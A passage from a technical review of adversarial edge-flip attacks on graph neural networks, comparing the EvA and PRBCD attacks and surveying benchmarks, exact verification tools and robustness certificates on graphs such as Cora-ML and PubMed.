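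The PRBCD attack on Soft-Median was at least partly adaptive. Akhondzadeh and colleagues kept the model differentiable during attacks, except for a step that keeps only the 64 largest weights for each node. They don't describe the further changes that made gradient attacks on Soft-Median stronger, so the six-point lead might shrink. Soft-Median still held up best against EvA, which needed a budget of at least 20% to lower the model's accuracy below that of one that ignores the edges.

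It is unclear whether PRBCD was adapted to GCN-SVD or GNNGuard, but the result on GCN-SVD suggests that any adaptation was inadequate. The adaptive gradient attack in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to 9% with a budget of 5% of all edges, or about one flip for every eight targets. PRBCD left accuracy at 73% with about one flip for every four targets. The two tests used different versions of Cora-ML and different training conditions, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a 64-point gap.

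EvA does poorly in the same comparison, leaving accuracy at 54%. It can attack a new defence without modification, while the adaptive attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop. But EvA didn't find the links between well-connected papers that break the defended model, even though it could run that model many times.

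## Is the comparison fair in computing cost, access and test conditions?

EvA and PRBCD had the same number of flips in these tests, but EvA uses more computing and PRBCD uses more information about the model. EvA's lead also changes with how researchers set up the test.

### Computing effort

At its usual settings, EvA runs the model on about 512,000 altered graphs, while PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps. These counts overstate the difference in computation, because a PRBCD step takes much more computation than an ordinary run of the model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave PRBCD a block of 500,000 candidate flips, so each step on Cora-ML processes half a million partial edges in addition to the graph's own 7,981 edges. Each step also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, which typically takes about twice as much computation as running the model.

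A rough comparison is to count the edges that each attack processes from start to finish, with every gradient step counted three times:

| Graph | EvA | PRBCD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 4.1 billion | 0.9 billion | 4.5 |
| PubMed | 22.7 billion | 1.0 billion | 23 |

The count leaves out the work for each node, which would add more to EvA's total. EvA therefore does more work on both graphs, but far less than 850 times as much.

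Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the time and memory each attack used on PubMed. They varied the number of rounds for both attacks, the population size and the number of graphs evaluated at once for EvA, and the block size for PRBCD. In runs of less than a minute, the two attacks did similar damage. With more time or memory, EvA became stronger, while PRBCD hardly changed. Evaluating fewer graphs at once reduced EvA's memory use and gave roughly the same accuracy, but took longer.

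This suggests that much of EvA's lead on PubMed comes from running for longer. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. Dong and colleagues distinguish between comparing searches that use the same amount of computation and comparing how much computation they need to reach the same result. When both attacks run for the same short time, they perform about equally well. With more time, EvA can do more damage than PRBCD did at any setting in the study, which matters more to someone looking for the worst case.

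The main tests used a PRBCD block half the size Geisler and colleagues had chosen on Cora-ML and one-fifth the size on PubMed. This probably made little difference, because PRBCD's results barely changed in the scaling tests with blocks from 500 to 4 million candidates. But the budget in those tests is unclear. The paper gives it as 0.1%, which would allow only about eight flips for nearly 2,000 targets and leave either attack little room to improve. A budget of 10% would allow about 840 flips, more than the smallest blocks could hold.

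PRBCD could also use extra time for restarts. Because its blocks are random, an evaluator could run it several times and keep the most damaging result. By the edge count above, one EvA attack takes as much computation as four PRBCD attacks on Cora-ML and 23 on PubMed. Restarts alone seem unlikely to close a 13-point gap, but they would show how much of it comes from EvA's extra computation.

### More computing on a large graph

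On ogbn-arxiv, Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased PRBCD's block from 3 million to 10 million candidates, but PRBCD remained far weaker than EvA with divide and conquer, which attacks the targets in small groups. They then applied divide and conquer to PRBCD without enlarging its block. This made PRBCD much stronger, but it still did less damage than EvA.

They report that blocks above 10 million didn't fit in the memory of their GPU, an Nvidia H100. Geisler and colleagues had used a block of 10 million on the same graph with 4.29 gigabytes, and a standard H100 has 80. With a more memory-efficient implementation, they could therefore probably test much larger blocks.

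PRBCD's improvement from divide and conquer may also come partly from extra computing. About 0.6% of node pairs in ogbn-arxiv include a member of any given group of 500 targets, so a random block of 3 million pairs contains about 18,000 candidates for that group. Dividing the targets doesn't change that number, but it gives each group its own series of gradient steps. If PRBCD used 98 groups, as EvA did, and took its usual 600 steps for each, it would take 58,800 steps in all.

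Running the undivided attack for the same number of steps would show how much of the gain comes from the division. Geisler and colleagues found that extra rounds can make up for a small block on large graphs, so PRBCD's flat results on PubMed may not apply to a graph with 70 times as many node pairs.

### What each attacker has to know

PRBCD needs the model's weights to compute gradients, while EvA needs only the predicted labels, from which it computes one accuracy figure for each altered graph. Over a full attack on Cora-ML, EvA does more damage with 512,000 accuracy figures than PRBCD does with 300 million gradient values.

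EvA is still impractical for an outside attacker. If the attacker could test candidates only by changing a live network, trying 512,000 sets of 75 flips would take more than 38 million changes to its links. If a service let users upload altered graphs, testing every set at one query per second would take almost six days. The 2018 genetic algorithm used about 1,000 queries per target, the DFDA search 300 and the bandit attack 50. EvA's total averages about 1,800 queries per target across 281 targets, but attacking a single target at the same settings would need all 512,000. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many runs may be unrealistic and leave a more efficient version to future work.

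Both attacks also need the true labels of their targets, EvA to compute accuracy and PRBCD to compute the margin. Some attackers know these labels, such as a fraudster who knows which of their own accounts are fraudulent. Others could use the model's predictions on the clean graph instead, but the attack would then look for changed predictions rather than errors. On Cora-ML, where a GCN starts with 81% accuracy, about 53 of the 281 predicted labels would be wrong. Flips that changed the predictions for those papers would not lower accuracy and might raise it.

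An outsider could avoid querying the real model by training a substitute and running EvA on that. But the outsider would then have the substitute's gradients too, so EvA's ability to work without gradients would no longer be an advantage. The attack's success would depend on how well the flips carried over to the real model.

EvA suits an evaluator much better. Someone testing their own model has the labels, can run the model privately as often as the hardware allows, and doesn't have to hide anything. An evaluator usually has the gradients as well, so it makes sense to run both EvA and a gradient-based attack and report the lower accuracy. EvA is most useful when a defence blocks the gradient or building a smooth substitute would take a lot of work.

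### When the model has already seen the test nodes

Most of the comparisons between EvA and PRBCD use the inductive setting. Akhondzadeh and colleagues adopted it because Gosch and colleagues had warned that a model in a transductive test could memorise the clean graph and ignore the attacker's changes. The model would then appear perfectly robust to attacks on the edges, but it would lose this apparent robustness when it had to classify new nodes.

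Models that weren't built to cheat can have the same problem. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled nodes, also give a false sense of robustness in this setting. In an inductive test, a model can't use the test nodes' original links because they weren't in its training data. Lee and Park, who developed a method for cleaning attacked graphs, also leave out the validation and test nodes during training for this reason.

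An ordinary GCN always computes its predictions from the graph it receives, so it can't simply switch to a stored copy. One might therefore expect the transductive setting to make little difference to how EvA and PRBCD compare. But in the transductive tests of Akhondzadeh and colleagues on Cora-ML, EvA's lead is much smaller:

| Model | Attack | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
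| GCN | LRBCD | 79.9% | 77.7% | 72.6% | 65.8% | 60.8% | 56.9% |
| GCN | PRBCD | 79.5% | 77.3% | 71.9% | 65.5% | 60.5% | 56.1% |
| GCN | EvA | 77.4% | 74.1% | 65.7% | 60.5% | 58.7% | 57.4% |
| GPRGNN | LRBCD | 79.2% | 77.1% | 71.7% | 62.7% | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| GPRGNN | PRBCD | 78.7% | 75.9% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| GPRGNN | EvA | 76.5% | 72.7% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 50.0% |

On the GCN, EvA's lead over PRBCD peaks at 6.2 points with a 5% budget and falls to 1.8 points at 15%, compared with a lead of 15.0 points at 15% in the inductive test. At 20%, PRBCD and LRBCD both do slightly more damage than EvA, although the differences are within the variation between splits. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' description of EvA as stronger here too holds only up to a budget of 15%.

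The smaller lead may be due more to the number of targets than to memorisation. With 281 targets and five splits, every average accuracy must be a multiple of 1/1,405. The inductive results for the GCN fit this, but the transductive ones don't, so the transductive test probably used a different number of targets. A common transductive split uses 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. That would give 2,248 targets on Cora-ML, and a 15% budget would then allow about 1,150 flips instead of 227.

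On other graphs, EvA's lead also tended to shrink at about a thousand flips or more, where its lists became too long to search well. More targets would help explain why LRBCD almost matches PRBCD. With a 20% budget, the attacker would have about 0.7 flips per target instead of 1.1, so a limit on flips at each node would matter less. Repeating the transductive test with 281 targets would separate the effect of the setting from that of the budget.

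### A large benchmark without EvA

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a much broader test of attacks on graph neural networks. They trained models 453,461 times. They used 354,501 of these runs to choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and the other 98,960 to evaluate the attacks.

The benchmark covers seven attacks: PRBCD, PGD, Nettack, three other established methods and a simple baseline. None of them uses evolutionary search to choose edge flips, so the benchmark can't be used to compare EvA with PRBCD. Unlike EvA's main tests, it uses targeted attacks, with one to five flips each, in a transductive setting where the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights. PRBCD therefore usually computes its flips on a substitute GCN.

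Its main lesson is how much the choice of targets affects the results. Many earlier studies followed Nettack's choice of 40 targets: the ten that the model classifies most confidently, the ten it only just gets right, and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues use 50 correctly classified nodes per run:

- ten with the most links
- ten with the fewest links
- ten with the highest margins
- ten with the lowest margins
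- ten chosen at random

Selecting some targets by degree lowered the attacks' success rates by about 10 percentage points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks fooled undefended models on 88% of the papers with one link, but 31% of those with ten. Success rates on targets with few links are therefore a poor guide to success rates on well-connected nodes.

EvA's global tests avoid this problem because they count every test node. But a global attacker can still choose where to use the budget, and both EvA and PRBCD mostly choose nodes with few links.

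Tuning the victim model's settings on validation data, as a company deploying the model would, changed the attacks' success rates by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19, and could also change their ranking. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead attacked a GCN with a fixed design of two layers and 64 hidden units. They tested EvA and PRBCD on the same model, so the fixed design doesn't obviously favour either attack, but the size of the gap between them could differ on a tuned model.

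The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses neither gradients nor the model's outputs. It decides at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the link to the one whose own features and neighbours' features have the largest total size. On undefended models, it was on average the weakest of the seven attacks on the three citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, but on defended models it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings.

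It also did well on ogbn-arxiv, where only three of the attacks could finish within the limit of 120 hours. The third was SGA, a gradient attack that works on a small part of the graph around the target. These are the shares of targets that the model misclassified after evasion attacks:

| Attack | GCN, 1 flip | GCN, 5 flips | GraphSAGE, 1 flip | GraphSAGE, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |
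| PRBCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |

With five flips, PRBCD was barely ahead of the baseline on the GCN and behind it on GraphSAGE. Its flips came from a substitute GCN, which may explain part of its weakness on GraphSAGE. SGA was much stronger on both models. Nettack also beat PRBCD in many tests on the smaller citation graphs, although PRBCD usually won when the victim was a GCN. So, at least for single targets, an attack that beats PRBCD does not necessarily beat other gradient attacks.

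PRBCD does have an advantage in cost, because its running time hardly depends on the size of the graph. Ngo and colleagues measured the time for 50 targets with one flip each:

| Attack | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 0.2 s | 1.8 s |
| SGA | 17 s | 18 s |
| Nettack | 20 s | 424 s |
| PGD | 111 s | 4,115 s |
| PRBCD | 159 s | 174 s |

PRBCD was the slowest of these attacks on Cora, but on PubMed it was more than 20 times as fast as PGD. Nettack's running time grew with the budget, reaching 1,754 seconds for five flips on PubMed, while PRBCD's stayed at about 173 seconds.

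### Replication and later attacks

It is unclear whether anyone outside Akhondzadeh's group has repeated the comparison between EvA and PRBCD. Aleksandar Bojchevski helped design both methods, so the group is less likely to have configured the PRBCD baseline badly, but this does not replace an independent test. The group submitted its code with the paper, which should make such a test easier.

Later work on evolutionary attacks has also addressed other problems, and none of the three papers described here tests whether EvA's lead holds up. The October 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues mentions EvA only briefly, as an example of evolving changes to a graph. The attack by Ma and colleagues adds new nodes instead of flipping edges. *SOPA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search to poison models that learn to represent a graph without labels.

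A hybrid of the two approaches might be stronger than either. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest combining gradients with evolutionary search, and Dong and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, memetic computing, which keeps a varied population and improves individual candidates with local information such as gradients. For edge flips, an attacker could use gradients to choose mutations instead of picking them at random, or include PRBCD's solution in the starting population. Because EvA always keeps its best candidates, the second option would guarantee an attack at least as strong as PRBCD's. Including LRBCD's solution in the same way would have prevented EvA's 6.5-point deficit on PubMed under local budgets.

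## How close does either attack come to the worst possible one?

A model's worst-case accuracy is its accuracy after the most damaging attack that the budget allows. For the models on which EvA and PRBCD competed, nobody knows this number, but researchers can bound it from both sides:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy after any attack

Attacks give an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. EvA left a GCN on Cora-ML with 53.0% accuracy at a 5% budget, so the worst possible attack would leave it with at most that. Robustness certificates, which prove that a prediction can't change under any perturbation within a stated budget, give a lower bound. If 30% of the nodes have a certificate and a correct prediction, no attack within that budget can push accuracy below 30%.

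PRBCD left the same GCN with 66.5% accuracy, so it fell at least 13.5 points short of the optimum. Akhondzadeh and colleagues are right that gradient attacks can be far from optimal, but this result doesn't show how far EvA is from the optimum. EvA can also fall well short, as it did on PubMed, where LRBCD beat it. In the targeted test, ten flips could break at least 14 of the 16 nodes on which PRBCD failed. EvA failed on the other two, which may be robust, or EvA may have missed the right flips.

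### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

Trying every possible attack is certain to find the worst one, but this is feasible only for tiny budgets, such as the single edge deletion that Dai and colleagues allowed in 2018. On Cora-ML, even an attacker who can only delete edges has about 3 × 10³² ways to choose ten of them.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid most of this work, but probably not in every case. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, prove that finding an attack is NP-complete even for one fixed two-layer model and an attacker who can only delete edges. Their proof turns the subset-sum problem into an attack. Suppose a node has five neighbours with the values 3, 5, 7, 9 and −14, and the model changes its prediction only if the remaining values sum to zero. The attacker has to find numbers among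 the first four that add up to 14 and delete the others. Deleting 3 and 7 works because it leaves 5 + 9 − 14 = 0.

Such results concern the hardest cases, and some models are easier. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, study π-PPNP, a close relative of APPNP that uses a random walk to mix the nodes' initial scores. Starting from node v, the walker follows a random outgoing link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to v. If πᵥ(u) is the share of time that the walker spends at node u, and H contains the scores, v's margin between its class y and a rival class c is

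m(v) = Σᵤ πᵥ(u) · (Hᵤ,y − Hᵤ,c)

The attacker changes links so that the walker spends more time at nodes that favour c. If the only limits are local budgets on each node's outgoing links, Bojchevski and Günnemann can find the best attack exactly in polynomial time:

1. Start with any set of flips.
2. Calculate how strongly a walk from each node favours c before it jumps back.
3. At each node, look for new links to nodes that favour c more than its current neighbours do on average, and for existing links to nodes that favour c less.
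4. Make the most useful of these changes at each node, up to its local budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the flips stop changing.

This works because a flip at one node doesn't use up another node's budget, so the best flips can be chosen separately at each node. These flips don't depend on which node is the target, so one run for each pair of classes is enough to check every node in the graph. A run with 10,000 changeable links took a few seconds. For any node that fails the check, an actual attack exists.

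Under a global budget, the nodes share a limited number of flips, which makes the problem NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee a result within an arbitrarily chosen percentage of the optimum in time polynomial in both the graph's size and the required precision. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore relax the problem to a linear program, which gives a lower bound on the margin. The node is safe if this bound is positive, but may or may not be safe if it is negative.

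Even the exact method for local budgets doesn't give the worst-case accuracy, because it checks each node separately, and the graph that is worst for one pair of classes may be harmless for another.

### Checking one node exactly

For models with ReLU units, exact methods rely on solvers that rule out many attacks at once. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, write the model as a mixed-integer program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each edge has a variable a that is 0 or 1. A neighbour with value x contributes the product a·x, which isn't linear, but if x always lies between l and u, four linear constraints on the contribution z do the same job:

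l·a ≤ z ≤ u·a and x − u(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ x − l(1 − a)

With a = 1 they force z = x, and with a = 0 they force z = 0. Similar constraints describe each ReLU.

The solver first lets the edge variables take fractional values, as PGD does. Because this relaxed problem is linear, the solver can find its true optimum, whereas PGD may stop at a poor solution. If the best fractional attack fails, no attack with whole flips can succeed. Otherwise the solver picks one edge and examines two cases, with the edge present and with it absent, a procedure called branch and bound.

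Narrow limits l and u let the solver rule out more cases. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours and the attacker can delete two edges. The sum is then at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, whereas a solver that ignored the budget would have to allow for anything from 0 to 15. Using the budget this way let Hojny and colleagues solve 266 more graph-classification cases. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extended exact verification to models that take the mean or maximum over neighbours. Its tool, GNNev, solves a series of relaxed problems and reuses work from one to the next.

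Lu and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with quick checks built for GNNs. Their tool, Roblight, marks every edge that the attacker may change as unknown and then works as follows:

1. **Test.** Set all unknown edges to their original state and run the model. If the prediction has changed, the flips made so far are a successful attack.
2. **Bound.** Calculate the lowest and highest value that each number in the model could take, layer by layer. If the true class's lowest score is above every rival's highest score, no attack exists in this branch.
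3. **Branch.** If neither check settles the matter, pick an unknown edge close to the target. Examine the case where the attacker flips it, which uses one unit of the budget, and then the case where it stays as it was.
4. **Infer.** If a node has used up its local budget, mark its remaining unknown edges as unchanged, since the attacker can no longer flip them.

In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every unknown edge, so a search over 20 deletable edges would call the checks about two million times. At the average rate that Lu and colleagues measured on Cora, the same search would make about 70 calls.

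They tested models with four layers and 32 hidden values per node, allowing 300 seconds for each target. The attacker could only delete edges. These are the results on Cora's 2,708 nodes for a model that sums over neighbours:

| Deletions allowed | Nodes decided by Roblight | Of these, proved safe | Average time | Nodes decided by GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 | 2,126 | 0.01 s | 2,289 |
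| 2 | 2,708 | 1,777 | 0.01 s | 1,920 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 1,470 | 0.02 s | 1,913 |
| 10 | 2,702 | 1,451 | 0.85 s | 2,000 |

GNNev took 20 to 29 seconds on average for the nodes it decided. With ten deletions per target, Roblight left six nodes undecided, so the share of predictions that survive every such attack is between 53.6% and 53.8%.

Roblight can also find the smallest number of deletions that changes a prediction. In a separate run with a longer time limit, 1,447 of the Cora nodes kept their prediction whichever edges the attacker deleted, while 580 changed after a single deletion. Most of the others took two to four deletions, and none for which Roblight found an answer took more than eight.

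These results cover only deletions, which strong global attacks hardly use. Hojny and colleagues explain that verifiers for large graphs leave out additions because a new edge can bring any node within range of the target. If the attacker can only delete edges, the verifier of a two-layer model can ignore every node more than two links from the target. On Cora, allowing additions would raise the number of possible changes from 5,429 directed edges to 7.3 million directed pairs.

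Lu and colleagues did allow additions when the task was to classify whole graphs, but these were biochemical graphs averaging 18 or 33 nodes, and the attacker could make at most five flips. For the summing model, Roblight decided all 1,128 cases on the smaller graphs and 3,556 of 3,600 on the larger ones.

None of these verification studies tests EvA or PRBCD, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues compare EvA only with other attacks. Nobody seems to have measured either attack against an exact optimum on the same model and budget. The closest evidence is the 2018 deletion test, which used older attacks and a budget of one.

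### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without inspecting the model's internals. The defender makes many noisy copies of the graph by randomly adding and deleting edges, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who flips a few edges changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a large enough majority remains a majority.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues use noise that deletes each existing edge with probability 0.4 and adds each absent one with probability 0.001. Suppose an attacker deletes three edges. The noise already deletes the same three edges in 0.4³ = 6.4% of the copies, so the defender has seen how the model votes without them. If the correct class wins 97% of all votes, then even if the other 3% all come from copies without those edges, the correct class still wins more than half of that 6.4%. After the attack, nearly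 all copies lack the three edges, so the correct class keeps its majority.

For r deletions, the correct class needs a share of the votes of roughly

1 − ½ · 0.4ʳ

A certificate requires 80% of the votes for one deletion, 96.8% for three and 99.5% for five. An added edge is much harder to certify against. The noise adds a given edge in only one copy in a thousand, so the votes give almost no information about how the model behaves when that edge is present. By the same reasoning, a certificate against a single added edge would require about 99.92% of the votes.

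The defender estimates the vote share from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It also applies only to the majority vote, so a certificate for a smoothed GCN does not give a lower bound on the accuracy of the ordinary GCN, which EvA reduced to 53.0%.

### One budget for many nodes

Most certificates cover one node at a time, which makes them too pessimistic about global attacks. Even if ten deletions could break any one of 1,251 predictions, the same ten might not break all of them. Counting the nodes certified against the full budget assumes that the attacker can use a different altered graph for every node.

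Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, instead calculate how many nodes a single altered graph could break. They use the fact that each prediction depends only on the part of the graph near the node, called its receptive field. Let bᵢ be the number of changes at place i in the graph, and let pₙ be the smallest number of changes in node n's receptive field that its own certificate doesn't cover. The collective certificate is the solution to

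minimise |T| − Σₙ tₙ subject to Σ_{i in n's field} bᵢ ≥ pₙ tₙ and Σᵢ bᵢ ≤ Δ

The variable tₙ can be 1 only if the attacker has made more changes near node n than its certificate covers. The minimum is the number of predictions guaranteed not to change.

Suppose a model correctly classifies ten papers whose receptive fields don't overlap, and the attacker can delete three edges in total. Individual certificates cover four of the papers against no deletions, four against one deletion and two against three. The bounds on worst-case accuracy are then:

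| Evidence | Bound |
|---|---|
| An attack breaks one paper | at most 90% |
| A stronger attack breaks two papers | at most 80% |
| Counting papers certified against three deletions | at least 20% |
| Collective certificate | at least 70% |

The collective bound is 70% because breaking a paper takes at least one deletion, so three deletions can break at most three papers. The true worst case is either 70% or 80%. An attack that broke a third paper would be optimal and would show that the worst case is 70%. If no such attack exists, a tighter certificate could show that it is 80% by proving that one deletion isn't enough for two of the four weakest papers, which would limit the attacker to breaking two of the ten. Overlapping fields would weaken the bound, because one deletion could count toward breaking several papers.

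For large graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables take fractional values. This gives the imaginary attacker more options, so the bound is still valid but may be looser. On Citeseer, their method raised the average number of feature deletions that a smoothed GCN could provably withstand from 7 to 352. The method also works for edge deletions. On Cora-ML, with a total budget of 1,000 deletions, adding a limit of one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes.

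The method loses its advantage when the attacker can add edges. A new edge can connect any two papers, so every paper's receptive field could include the whole graph. Schuchardt and colleagues consider additions less relevant in practice, but EvA and PRBCD rely on them almost entirely. None of these certificates gives a useful lower bound for the ordinary GCN on Cora-ML with 75 flips. From these certificates, we can only conclude that its worst-case accuracy is between 0% and 53.0%.

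### Attacking the certificates

Attacks can also target certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to reduce the share of nodes certified against three deletions and no additions. The model was a smoothed GPRGNN, adversarially trained on Cora-ML with PRBCD.

As with conformal prediction, EvA can optimise this objective directly, here by counting the nodes whose vote share is above the certification threshold. Drawing a separate set of noisy graphs for each candidate would take a lot of computation, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues draw the noise once for the clean graph and redraw it only for the edges that a candidate flips. They also cut the population to about a tenth of its usual size. Reusing the noise isn't rigorous enough for a real certificate, so they evaluate the final attack with the proper procedure.

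The share of certified nodes fell, while the smoothed model's accuracy stayed about the same. With a 5% budget, the share of nodes that were both correctly predicted and certified dropped below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. Edge flips can't change that model's predictions, so by this measure the smoothed GNN was no longer worth using.

Certificates issued for the clean graph remain true after the attack. Suppose a paper's correct class wins 98% of the votes on the clean graph. That is above the 96.8% threshold, so no three deletions from the clean graph can change the prediction. EvA then flips about 75 edges, mostly by adding new ones, and the vote share falls to 90%. The prediction is still correct, but the defender can no longer certify it on the altered graph. The original certificate covered only three deletions from the clean graph and didn't guarantee that the prediction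 could also be certified on nearby graphs.

This attack makes certification less useful but, unlike EvA's attack on conformal prediction, doesn't break any guarantee. A bank that acts only on certified predictions would have to send many more cases to human reviewers. Testing the model on labelled nodes wouldn't reveal the attack, since accuracy hardly changes, but a sudden fall in the share of certified nodes might.
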